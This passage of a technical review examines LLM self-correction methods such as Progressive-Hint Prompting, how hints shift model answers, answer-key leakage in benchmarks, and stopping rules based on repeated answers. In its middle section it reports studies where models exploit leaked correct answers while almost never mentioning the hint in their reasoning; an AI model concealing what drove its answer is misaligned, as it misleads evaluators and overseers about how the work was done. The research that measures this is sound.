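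Choosing one round for the whole benchmark is a much milder use of the answer key, comparable to choosing a prompt's wording by its test score. Reporting the best of twelve rounds reveals at most 3.6 bits about the key in total, while choosing the best round separately for each question can reveal that much per question.

### Checkers that a user really has

Stopping at the first right answer is legitimate if the user can also tell that it is right. Huang and colleagues make an exception for code, where a programmer can run unit tests, short programs that compare the code's output with the expected output. Similarly, a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof without needing a copy of a correct proof. In these cases, users would also get the gains from wrong-to-right changes, and the empty right-to-wrong cell is a real benefit of the procedure. Kamoi and colleagues found in their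 survey that self-correction works well on tasks with reliable external feedback.

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translate reasoning problems into logic programs, and repeatedly revising those programs raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. Running a program shows whether it crashed or returned no solution, so revisions that respond to these failures need no answer key.

Whether it is fair to use tests to decide when a model should stop revising depends on who has the tests. Many coding benchmarks use hidden unit tests as the answer key. When Javaji and colleagues asked models to keep improving their code, the strongest models did best in round 1, with a pass rate of 90% for Claude Sonnet 4 under one instruction, but their pass rates often fell to near zero by round 4. A programmer with their own tests would have kept the version that passed. In the experiment, though,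 the tests were the ones used for scoring, so using them to decide when to stop would have leaked the answer key.

A checker can also be incomplete, as a number puzzle from *KOR-Bench* illustrates. The task is to fill the gaps in a grid so that every row and column has a given sum, using each number only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced this grid:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
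| 6 | 12 | 5 | 8 |

All seven sums are right, but 6 and 11 each appear twice. A short program that checks every rule would reject the grid without access to the solution, and a user could run it on any new puzzle of this kind. A program that checked only the sums would accept the grid and end the run on a wrong answer.

Such gaps limit how high the score can go. Suppose that in the invented example the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 20% of wrong ones, independently each time. A wrong base answer then has only a 50% chance of ever being corrected, and accuracy levels off at 80% instead of 100%.

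*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which errors are not independent. It plants misreadings of the task in a model and tests whether repeated self-improvement with external feedback removes them. It concludes that feedback "corrects only what it can contradict". If a model misreads a specification and writes its own unit tests from the same misreading, its faulty code will pass them every time, so more rounds will not help.

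## How strongly a hint pulls the next answer

If a procedure never uses the answer key, a hint can affect the score only by changing the model's next answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* by adding sentences such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions.

### A nearly constant shift in log-odds

Guo and colleagues tested three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each model, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a target from MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions. The target is the option that the hint names, whether or not it is correct. Targets ranged from options the model almost never picked without a hint to options it almost always picked. Each model answered every question without a hint and with the same hint attributed separately to a professor, a friend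 and a dog. Qwen and Gemma answered each question 500 times per condition and SmolLM3 200 times, reasoning at length before each answer.

A simple formula describes the results well. Let pᵢ be the probability of the hinted answer i without the hint, and pⱼ that of any other answer j. With the hint, the probabilities become

P(i) = pᵢ × exp(Δ) / Z and P(j) = pⱼ / Z, where Z = 1 + pᵢ(exp(Δ) − 1)

The hint multiplies the probability of the hinted answer by exp(Δ), and dividing all the probabilities by Z makes them sum to 1 again. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Δ is the log-odds shift, the change in log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the hinted answer.

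Suppose a model picks A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a hint names D with Δ = 2.40. Since exp(2.40) is about 11, the hint raises D's weight from 0.10 to 1.10. The four weights then add up to 2.00, and dividing by that total gives 20%, 15%, 10% and 55%. D is now the most likely answer, and A is still twice as likely as C.

The figure of 2.40 is Qwen's mean shift for a hint from the dog, and its mean for the professor was 3.86. Gemma's means were 2.08 for the dog and 3.42 for the professor. In all three models, friends had almost the same influence as dogs. The next table applies the formula to Qwen's means, including the one for a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

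| Source of the hint | Mean shift | 10% becomes | 50% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actor | 0.44 | 15% | 61% | 93% |
| Dog | 2.40 | 55% | 92% | 99% |
| Professor | 3.86 | 84% | 98% | 99.8% |

These figures are for a pair with an average shift, but individual pairs varied a lot. For Qwen and the dog, the standard deviation across pairs was about 1.2.

The formula is useful because the average shift hardly depended on how likely the target was to begin with. Guo and colleagues drew a smoothed curve of the shift for each model and source between unhinted probabilities of 10% and 90%. All nine curves were fairly level, with standard deviations below 0.23, although the highest and lowest points of one were about 1 unit apart. Above 90%, the measured shift falls, partly because a model that already picks the target in nearly all of 500 runs can't pick it much more often.

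With a separate Δ for every source and every pair of question and target, the formula removed 95 to 99% of the mismatch between the hinted and unhinted distributions. This is an easy test, because a fitted Δ reproduces the hinted answer's probability exactly and leaves room for error only in the other three options. For a harder test, Guo and colleagues split Δ into one number for the source and one for the pair, estimated both without one source's responses to a pair, and predicted those responses. The error was about a quarter to a third of the error with a single shift per source. So if the dog sways a model on a question, the professor usually does too.

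### Sources that know nothing

The pull would be reasonable if it matched the reliability of the source. To test this, Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to a predictor with a stated accuracy r that otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Such a predictor names a given option with probability r if the option is right and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong. Dividing the first by the second gives the shift that Bayes' rule recommends:

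Δ = log(3r/(1 − r))

At r = 25%, the predictor is no better than chance and the shift should be zero. Below 25% it should be negative, because the hint is then evidence against the option it names. The mean shifts measured on 200 pairs per model were quite different.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
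| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

A hint from a predictor described as no better than chance raised the share of runs in which Qwen picked the target from 49% to 85%, and Gemma's share from 49% to 72%. The models mostly ignored the predictor's stated accuracy rather than simply trusting hints too much, since Gemma moved less than half as far as it should have for a predictor with 95% accuracy.

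The formula can also be used in reverse to find how accurate a source would have to be to justify a given shift. Qwen's shift of 2.40 for the dog would be justified if the source were correct 79% of the time. In one run Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Its shift of 3.86 for the professor would be justified if the source were correct 94% of the time.

Plain wording had more effect than percentages. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the mean shift was −3.1 for Qwen and −1.5 for Gemma. A warning not to rely on a hint in a retrieved web page lowered the shift by 1 to 2 units, but the shift stayed clearly positive.

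Guo and colleagues suggest that training could produce this behavior. They trained a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. Afterwards, the uninformative source also had a substantial pull, and the average shift was roughly constant over the middle range, as in the language models. This shows that such training is enough to produce the behavior, but they do not claim that Qwen or Gemma acquired it this way.

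### From a dog's guess to the model's own answer

Hint feedback uses the model's own answers as hints, but none of the hints above came from the model itself. The three models also have only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, because hundreds of runs per question would have cost too much on large ones. The size of the shift in a current frontier model is therefore unknown.

There is direct evidence that seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more likely to repeat it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked again, adding made-up advice attributed to another model and either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx". Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer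 was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blanked out, Gemma never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers is even, a question it always gets right, and in some runs they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it must have been reading the question again. It still kept about a quarter of the planted answers, which it would never have given by itself, although in some of those runs the invented advice supported the wrong answer.

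Where the hint appears may also matter. In a case study in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models to leave Lincoln out of a list. The models attributed the omission to the user's request when the instruction was in the user's prompt, but treated it as their own decision when the same words were in their reasoning. Progressive-Hint Prompting partly resembles both cases, since the hint is in the question and the model then repeats it at the start of its reply. But leaving out a name is a different task from solving a problem, so this evidence is only suggestive.

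If a model's own answers pull like other hints, the pull alone can change accuracy. Suppose that a model samples its answers, that the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each, and that its own answer pulls as strongly as the dog did on Qwen. When round 1 is right, the formula gives an 88% chance that round 2 is right too. When round 1 is wrong, the chance is 20%. Accuracy in round 2 is then

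0.40 × 88% + 0.60 × 20% = 47.2%

This is a gain of 7 points, although the model has checked nothing. The most popular answer is the most likely to become the hint and to be kept once it is the hint, so the second round works a little like a vote. If the most popular answer is wrong, accuracy falls. For example, with the right answer at 20%, one wrong answer at 60% and two others at 10% each, it falls from 20% to 18.4%. The same pull makes the model more likely to repeat an answer, so runs that stop when an answer repeats end sooner.

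Without sampling there is no such vote. Under the greedy decoding that Zheng and colleagues used, a pull towards the previous answer would mostly make the model repeat it. The corrections in their runs need another explanation, such as the new worked examples or actual rethinking.

### Solved or copied

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues helps to separate copying from solving. Using text-davinci-003, they took the first answer from one of their three prompts (plain, chain-of-thought or long worked solutions) and fed it as a hint into the hinted version of the same prompt or another. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, in percent:

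| | Hints from plain prompt | Hints from chain-of-thought prompt | Hints from long worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hints' own accuracy | 15.9 | 56.1 | 67.0 |
| Plain prompt, hinted | 16.0 | 50.2 | 60.3 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, hinted | 52.3 | 57.5 | 62.6 |
| Long worked solutions, hinted | 65.5 | 70.6 | 71.6 |

A model that copied every hint would have the same accuracy as the hints, while one that ignored them would get the same result in all three columns. With the plain prompt, the model is much closer to copying, as its accuracy is about 85% of the way from 15.9 to the accuracy of the better hints. It also writes no working with this prompt, so it had little chance to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

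With the prompt that used long worked solutions, by contrast, hints that were wrong 84% of the time lowered accuracy only from 67.0% to 65.5%. Chain-of-thought hints raised it to 70.6%, higher than either prompt achieved alone. The model kept right hints more often than wrong ones, since it could not have reached that score by copying every hint or ignoring them all. The hinted prompt's reworded examples could account for some of the improvement over 67.0%, but the 5.1-point difference between the two hinted scores must come from the quality of the hints.

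The totals do not show how often the model did so. In the plain prompt's second column, at least 5.9% of the questions had a right hint but a wrong final answer. The true share could be higher if the model also corrected some wrong hints. Measuring it would require comparing each hint with the final answer, separately for right and wrong hints.

The worked examples could themselves teach a model to copy. If every example has a correct hint, the answer always equals the hint, and a model that imitates the pattern will repeat whatever it receives. Zheng and colleagues therefore varied the hints in the examples, with these results in percent:

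| Hints in the worked examples | Long solutions, GSM8K | Long solutions, six benchmarks | Chain of thought, GSM8K | Chain of thought, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint feedback | 67.0 | 77.63 | 56.1 | 76.33 |
| Correct only | 68.6 | 78.14 | 57.0 | 76.96 |
| Wrong only | 70.2 | 79.08 | 57.9 | 76.74 |
| Both | 71.6 | 79.78 | 57.5 | 76.96 |

With the long solutions, correct hints alone helped least, as one would expect if they encourage copying. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a prompt needs both correct and wrong hints. The chain-of-thought results offer little support for this conclusion, because examples with only correct hints tie with the mixture on average and examples with only wrong hints do best on GSM8K. The 1.6-point gap between correct and wrong hints in the first column is about 21 questions out of 1,319, so the ablation is weak evidence either way.

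### Right answers used without a word

The clearest sign of copying would be a model that gets hard problems right only when given the answer. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Some hints quoted a professor, and others looked like confidential data left in the prompt by mistake. The correct hints came from the answer key, so the leak was deliberate. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems and, in brackets, how often another model, GPT-4o mini, judged that the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

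| Hint | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 2 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 68.5 |
| Correct, from a professor | 47.9 (4.2) | 94.4 (0.0) |
| Correct, as confidential data | 70.8 (3.1) | 92.5 (5.7) |
| Correct, from a professor, as a sum to work out | 25.5 (14.3) | 75.3 (78.1) |
| Wrong, from a professor | 18.9 (2.2) | 62.9 (25.7) |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 30 or 53 points when the hint gave the number outright, though the hint was almost never mentioned in its reasoning. Most of the gain disappeared when the hint gave the same number as an arithmetic expression with two operations. A model that used the hint to check its answer could have evaluated the expression first, so the large gain seems to depend on having the finished number to repeat.

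Both models date from 2024. Some of the percentages are based on few answers. Marioriyad and colleagues scored only replies in the required format, and Gemini produced just 35 such replies on AIME when given wrong hints from a professor.

On AIME, a wrong number from the professor had much less effect than the right one. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on MATH-500, where it scored 78.6% without a hint, 86.0% with a correct hint from the professor and 75.5% with a wrong one. This asymmetry could mean that the models check the hints, but a constant log-odds shift would produce a similar one without any checking. The researchers made the wrong hints for mathematics problems by multiplying the correct answer by a random factor and adding a random offset, so the model would hardly ever have given those answers without the hint. A log-odds shift of 2.40 raises an answer's probability from 30% to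 83%, but from 0.1% to only about 1%.

The pattern did not hold on GSM-Hard, a set of harder grade-school problems. Gemini scored 68.0% there without a hint, 89.4% with the right number from the professor and 44.9% with a wrong one, so the wrong number lowered its score by slightly more (23.1 points) than the right one raised it (21.4 points). GPT-4o lost an average of 9.5 points across all the wrong hints and gained 5.3 across all the correct ones, and its losses came from the hints written as sums to work out. A wrong hint can therefore lower accuracy a lot even when the model was unlikely to give that answer without it.

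In hint feedback, the wrong hints are answers plausible enough for the model to have given, rather than random numbers. If a hint shifts the model toward the hinted answer by a roughly constant amount, experiments with arbitrary wrong hints understate how hard it is for a model to abandon its own mistakes.

Models seldom mention the hint, so a more objective measure is how early the answer appears in their reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the answer-first rate as the share of reasoning traces that state the correct answer within the first 20% of their length. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems under different instructions and kept only traces with correct final answers. The rate was 26.6% when the model did not see the answer and 47.4% when it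 saw the answer and had to write reasoning that reached it. The median point at which the answer first appeared was 59% of the way through the trace when the model had not seen it and 30% when it had.

Seeing the answer was only part of the cause. The rate was 36.0% when the prompt still included the answer but told the model to derive the result first and reveal the answer at the end. Lee and colleagues then trained copies of the model on the traces. Compared with training on traces written without the answer, training on traces from the request to reach the answer lowered MATH-500 scores by 16.2 points. The instruction to derive first lowered them by 4.3 points, and two more neutral instructions by 1.3 and 0.7. These losses come from training, not from hints at test time, but they suggest that whether a model works backwards from an answer depends largely on wording. "Please re-answer"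 is closer to the neutral instructions than "The answer is near to" is.

Hint feedback can inflate the answer-first rate. A Progressive-Hint reply opens by repeating the hints, so it would count as answer-first whenever one of them is right, even if a full derivation follows. An evaluator would have to remove those opening sentences before measuring the rate. A model may also state an answer early as the first step in testing it.

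### When a hint prompts checking

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, argue that a hint can improve reasoning even if it is uninformative. Their prompt proposes an answer, warns that it may be wrong, and asks the model to check it before solving the problem. For mathematics the proposed answer was always 1, so it serves as a sham hint, unrelated to the model's earlier answers.

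A model that copied a hint of 1 would get almost every answer wrong, yet accuracy rose for all six models tested on mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model, went from 61.6% to 74.5% on GSM8K and from 47.4% to 56.2% on MATH-500. The larger Qwen2.5-14B, also from 2024, went from 90.9% to 95.8% on GSM8K and from 75.6% to 78.8% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro reached 94.9% with about 30% fewer errors, a difference of roughly four questions.

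Wu and Yao explain the gain with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is $0.10, but the correct answer is $0.05. To check whether the ball could cost $1, the model has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. Having written down both conditions, the model is more likely to satisfy both when it solves the puzzle.

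If a check eliminates a wrong answer that had a share w of the probability, every other answer rises from p to p/(1 − w). The model would never have given 1 as an answer without the hint, so w is close to zero and ruling out the 1 cannot explain an improvement. Any benefit has to come from what the model writes while checking. This result is therefore the best evidence that hints can do more than pull the next answer toward themselves.

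It is less clear that the hint caused the gain. The prompt also includes instructions to check and explain, and it supplies the reply's opening words, "If the answer 1 is correct". Replies on GSM8K were 46% longer on average. A prompt with the same instructions but no proposed answer might produce much of the gain. When Wu and Yao proposed the true answer instead, accuracy rose further, but that extra gain could be due to checking, copying or both.

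Checking also fails sometimes. In a problem about omelettes, a model correctly rejected the hinted answer of 1, but then counted the three eggs per omelette twice and answered 21 dozen instead of 7. It had answered correctly with an ordinary prompt. Wu and Yao found such losses mainly in smaller models. The gains were also smaller on GPQA-Diamond, at 1.0 to 4.6 points for the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, compared with 3.2 to 12.8 on the mathematics benchmarks. A model can put a proposed price back into the bat-and-ball puzzle and see that it doesn't fit, but if it lacks the fact that a science question depends on, it can't check a proposed answer that way.

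## Stopping when an answer repeats

A procedure that asks the same question repeatedly needs a rule for when to stop. The rule alone can change the score, even if no prompt contains a hint and nobody consults the answer key. Progressive-Hint Prompting stops when two consecutive answers match. H-GIVR, Yang and colleagues' method for questions about images, stops when a new answer matches any earlier one.

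### How long each rule can run

Under the consecutive rule, prompting never stops if the model keeps alternating between A and B, and the list of hints grows with every round. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo, when given more than ten hints, sometimes responded with a request for just one hint instead of an answer.

On multiple-choice questions, H-GIVR's rule limits the number of rounds. With K options and only valid outputs, the model must repeat an earlier answer by round K + 1, so a run takes at most three rounds with two options and five with four. In one of the paper's examples, a two-option question about a bird feeder experiment, the model answered A, then B, then B. It had already given both options before round 3, so any valid answer would have ended the run.

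Invalid outputs can break this limit. On difficult questions the models sometimes answered "None", and after several of these in a row H-GIVR accepts the first valid answer without waiting for it to recur. Open-ended questions have no K, so Yang and colleagues cap every run at ten rounds and return the latest answer if nothing has repeated. Taken literally, their pseudocode also returns the answer from round 9 when the first repetition comes in round 10, which is presumably a mistake. The cap should seldom matter, since the average was between 2.57 and 4.04 calls per question. Open-ended questions usually needed more calls than multiple-choice ones.

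### The consecutive rule without a hint

A simplified case isolates the effect of the stopping rule. Suppose a question has two options, and the model picks the right one with probability p on every call, independently of its earlier answers. Let q = 1 − p, and let R and W denote right and wrong answers. This idealisation leaves out hints and requires sampling, since greedy decoding would end every run in round 2.

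A run finishes on the right answer only if it alternates for a while and then ends in RR. If it starts with R, the possible runs are RR, RWRR, RWRWRR and so on. Each extra pair of alternating answers multiplies the probability by pq, so these runs have a total probability of

p² + p²(pq) + p²(pq)² + … = p²/(1 − pq)

If the run starts with W, the possibilities are WRR, WRWRR and so on, which have the same probabilities multiplied by q. Adding the two groups gives

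final accuracy = p²(1 + q)/(1 − pq) = p²(2 − p)/(1 − p + p²)

For p = 0.6, this is 0.36 × 1.4/0.76, or 66.3%. The rule has added 6.3 points with no hint and no key.

The number of calls follows in the same way. Every run takes two calls. It needs a third if the first two answers differ, which has probability 2pq, and a fourth if the first three alternate, which has probability p²q + pq² = pq. Each later pair of calls repeats these two probabilities with another factor of pq, so

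average calls = 2 + 3pq/(1 − pq)

For p = 0.6, the expected number of calls is 2 + 0.72/0.76, or about 2.95. A vote over three independent answers would score 64.8% with nearly the same number of calls.

By the formula, final accuracy is higher than p when p is between 0.5 and 1, and lower when p is between 0 and 0.5. For p = 0.3, it is 0.09 × 1.7/0.79, or about 19%. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe the same threshold for voting in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the majority is right tends to 1 if p is above 0.5 and to 0 if p is below it.

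Single-pass accuracy on a whole benchmark is therefore not enough to predict the effect. Suppose p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Single-pass accuracy is still 60%, but the rule gives 97.9% on the first half and 19.4% on the second, for an average of 58.6%.

### What a hint does to the rule

Now suppose the prompt includes the last answer as a hint, which shifts the log-odds of that answer by 1.5. By the tilt formula of Guo and colleagues, this multiplies the odds of repeating the answer by exp(1.5), or about 4.48. The shift of 1.5 is only an illustration, and is smaller than the mean shifts they measured for a dog's guess.

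With p = 0.6, the odds of a right answer without a hint are 1.5 to 1. After a right answer, they rise to 6.72 to 1, so the next answer is right 87.1% of the time. After a wrong answer, the odds of another wrong one rise from 0.67 to 1 to 2.99 to 1, so the model repeats its mistake 74.9% of the time and corrects it 25.1% of the time.

Let F(R) be the chance of finishing on the right answer when the latest answer is right, and F(W) the chance when it is wrong. A run whose latest answer is right either ends there or moves to a wrong answer, and a run whose latest answer is wrong can finish right only by changing first:

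F(R) = 0.871 + 0.129 × F(W)

F(W) = 0.251 × F(R)

The solution is F(R) = 0.900 and F(W) = 0.226. Since the base answer is right 60% of the time, final accuracy is 0.6 × 0.900 + 0.4 × 0.226, or 63.0%.

The remaining calls, C(R) and C(W), satisfy similar equations:

C(R) = 1 + 0.129 × C(W)

C(W) = 1 + 0.251 × C(R)

These give 1.17 and 1.29. Including the first call, the average is 1 + 0.6 × 1.17 + 0.4 × 1.29, or about 2.22 calls.

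The hint saves about a quarter of the calls but loses about half of the gain, because it makes answers in round 2 more likely to match those in round 1 whether or not they are right. Without a hint, the first two answers agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%, and a confirmed answer is right 0.36/0.52 = 69.2% of the time. With the hint, they agree with probability 0.6 × 0.871 + 0.4 × 0.749 = 82.2%, but a confirmed answer is right only 0.522/0.822 = 63.5% of the time. A right answer is still more likely to be repeated than a wrong one, but only by a factor of 0.871/0.749 = 1.16, compared with 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 without the hint.

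The next table applies the model to other values of p, with the average number of calls in brackets. With two options, H-GIVR's rule accepts the first answer to get two votes, so its accuracy is p²(3 − 2p), the same as for a majority vote of three.

| Single-pass accuracy (%) | Any earlier answer recurs, no hint | Two in a row match, no hint | Two in a row match, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.6 (2.42) | 19.4 (2.80) | 24.5 (2.20) |
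| 50 | 50.0 (2.50) | 50.0 (3.00) | 50.0 (2.22) |
| 60 | 64.8 (2.48) | 66.3 (2.95) | 63.0 (2.22) |
| 80 | 89.6 (2.32) | 91.4 (2.57) | 86.9 (2.17) |

In this model, the hint moves final accuracy back towards single-pass accuracy, so it also reduces the accuracy lost on questions that the language model usually gets wrong. A very strong hint would make every run end in round 2 with the base answer. The analysis leaves out the possibility that a hint prompts the language model to check its work, which would raise p.

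Two findings about call counts fit this account, though neither proves it. Zheng and colleagues found that runs were generally shorter with weaker prompts. They explain that a stronger prompt helps the model abandon wrong hints. But copying would also shorten runs, and with the plain prompt the model came close to copying. Yang and colleagues found that adding a step-by-step instruction or worked examples to H-GIVR generally reduced the number of calls and often lowered accuracy. They suggest that the model was more likely to stay with its earlier mistakes.

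In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested how well fixed chances of changing between right and wrong answers predict a model's accuracy. They asked each question once, then followed up nine times with prompts such as "Think again". They estimated the rates of change from right to wrong and from wrong to right on 80% of the questions, and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the prediction for the tenth answer was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

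That is good evidence that fixed rates describe average accuracy when nothing stops the rounds. Stopping when an answer repeats is harder to describe, because questions with stable answers leave first and the remaining ones are not typical. A model that tracks only whether answers are right or wrong also doesn't capture whether two wrong answers match, which makes a large difference when there are more than two options.

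### When wrong answers do not coincide

On open-ended questions, repetition can be strong evidence. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 40% on each independent call and that no wrong answer ever occurs twice. Under H-GIVR's rule, only the right answer can then end a run before the cap. The chance that it occurs at least twice in ten rounds is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ − 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ = 95.4%

where the first subtraction removes runs with no right answer and the second removes runs with exactly one. Some of the runs with exactly one have it in round 10, where the cap returns it anyway. This adds 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or 0.4 points, and brings final accuracy to about 96% in an average of 4.9 calls. A model that is wrong more often than right has become nearly always right, and the answer key played no part.

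Without a cap, the consecutive rule would do even better here, because only the right answer could appear twice in a row. But it would need (1 + p)/p² = 8.75 calls on average, because right answers end the run only when they are consecutive.

The result depends almost entirely on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the right answer still has a probability of 40%, but one particular wrong answer has 30% and the other 30% is still scattered. The run then stops when either of those two answers occurs twice, and it stops on the right one about 61% of the time. If all the wrong calls give the same answer, H-GIVR's rule yields 35% accuracy, which is worse than the 40% from a single call.

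Hints matter less when the wrong answers are scattered. A log-odds shift of 1.5 would raise the chance of repeating the right answer from 40% to 75%, while a very rare wrong answer would stay rare. This assumes the shift is the same for very rare answers, but the GSM-Hard results make that doubtful.

Systematic errors repeat even without hints. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's greedy answer to each question with 15 sampled answers. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. A run on such a question would almost certainly end in round 2 under either rule.

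Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. The questions tested science and trivia, not multi-step mathematics, and the models date from 2024. If the pattern holds for newer models, a growing share of the remaining errors will be the kind that repetition stopping accepts at once.

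### What the number of calls reveals

Under the consecutive rule, the final answer can differ from the base answer only if the run takes at least three calls, since a run of two calls ends because the second answer matches the first. This turns an average call count into a limit on how many answers changed. Let N be the number of calls for a question. N − 2 is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever there is a third call, so

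share of answers changed ≤ share of runs with N ≥ 3 ≤ average of N − 2

In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 2.0507 calls per question on GSM8K. An answer needs at least two calls to repeat, so at most about 5% of the final answers differed from the base answer. The true share may be lower, because some runs took more than three calls and some could have returned to the base answer.

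The limit also constrains the transition table, because the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong shares can add up to at most 5.07%. Accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, which makes the wrong-to-right share 0.6 points larger. So at most 2.8% of the questions went from wrong to right and at most 2.2% from right to wrong. On SingleEQ, a set of simple word problems, GPT-4 averaged 2.0019 calls, so hints could have changed at most 0.2% of the answers. Accuracy there stayed at 93.1%.

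The bound weakens as the average number of calls rises. GPT-4 averaged 2.2913 calls on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, so at most 29% of its answers could have changed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it averaged 2.8494 calls, so up to 85% could have changed. At an average of three or more, the bound is useless because every answer could have changed.

Call counts can also show how often repetition confirmed a mistake. When Zheng and colleagues combined hints with self-consistency, they chose each round's answer by vote. With text-davinci-003, chain-of-thought prompts and 40 samples per round, GSM8K questions took an average of 2.0530 rounds, so at least 94.7% of them stopped in round 2. Final accuracy was 68.4%. Even if every correctly answered question stopped in round 2, at least 94.7 − 68.4 = 26.3% of all questions stopped in that round on a wrong answer.

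With 5 samples per round, the average was 2.5458 rounds and accuracy was 66.3%. Larger votes made the answers much more stable but only slightly more accurate. The model dates from 2022 and a current one would have a different rate, but the calculation works for any run of the consecutive rule if the average number of rounds is reported.

### Agreement among independent samples

Self-consistency has stopping rules of its own, which end the sampling once one answer has a clear lead. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, describe a widely used one from 2023. It compares the votes for the two leading answers and estimates the probability that the leader would keep its majority if sampling went on forever. With n votes for the leader and none for any other answer, the estimate is

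1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹

Progressive-Hint Prompting stops after two matching answers, which give 87.5%. A rule that requires 95% would need four matching answers in a row, which give 96.9%.

Later work has refined these rules. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses prior information to reduce the number of samples, and *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes methods that certify, with a statistical guarantee, that an answer has an absolute majority or is the single most likely one. These methods estimate what *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) calls the "mode of the model's answer distribution", so a certified answer can still be wrong. The guarantee also does not carry over to hinted rounds, where seeing an answer makes the model more likely to give it again.

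### Agreement within one line of reasoning

Other researchers look for repeated answers inside a single reasoning trace, to avoid generating the rest of it. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, interrupt the model at sentence boundaries, prompt it for its current answer, and stop once several consecutive answers match. With a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this raised accuracy on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, from 35.0% to 38.4% and used 37% fewer tokens. But accuracy fell from 91.0% to 55.0% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2024.

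Liu and Wang had reason to expect better results, since answers typically settled well before the end of a trace. But they identified that point by looking back over the finished trace to find when the answer stopped changing for good. A rule applied during the reasoning can check only whether the answer has stayed the same so far, and the answer may still change later.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) tried the same rule on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Their own method checks for matching answers only after a separate detector finds that the reasoning has begun to repeat itself, and it also requires high confidence in the answer. It scored 82.5% with 28% fewer tokens.

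To see whether a stricter agreement rule could avoid the losses, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions that varied how many recent answers had to agree, how large a share of them, and when the checks took place. They set three standards in advance. The strictest on accuracy allowed a loss of one point and required a saving of 10% of the tokens, and the others allowed larger losses but required larger savings. No version met any of the standards, but a method that relied on the model's confidence in its answer met all three.

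On one MATH-500 problem, the model gave the wrong answer 37 ten times in a row before finding the correct answer, 46. Stopping only after twelve matching answers still ended 216 runs on an answer the model would later have abandoned. The model would have corrected a mistake in 155 of these runs and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 16.

These failures make hint feedback look riskier than it is. Each check interrupts the model's reasoning and forces an answer. In the first tenth of a trace, two wordings of the request produced different answers 54% of the time, so many early answers were little more than placeholders. A round of Progressive-Hint Prompting lets the model finish reasoning, and Mo and colleagues found that agreement did track correctness once a trace was complete.

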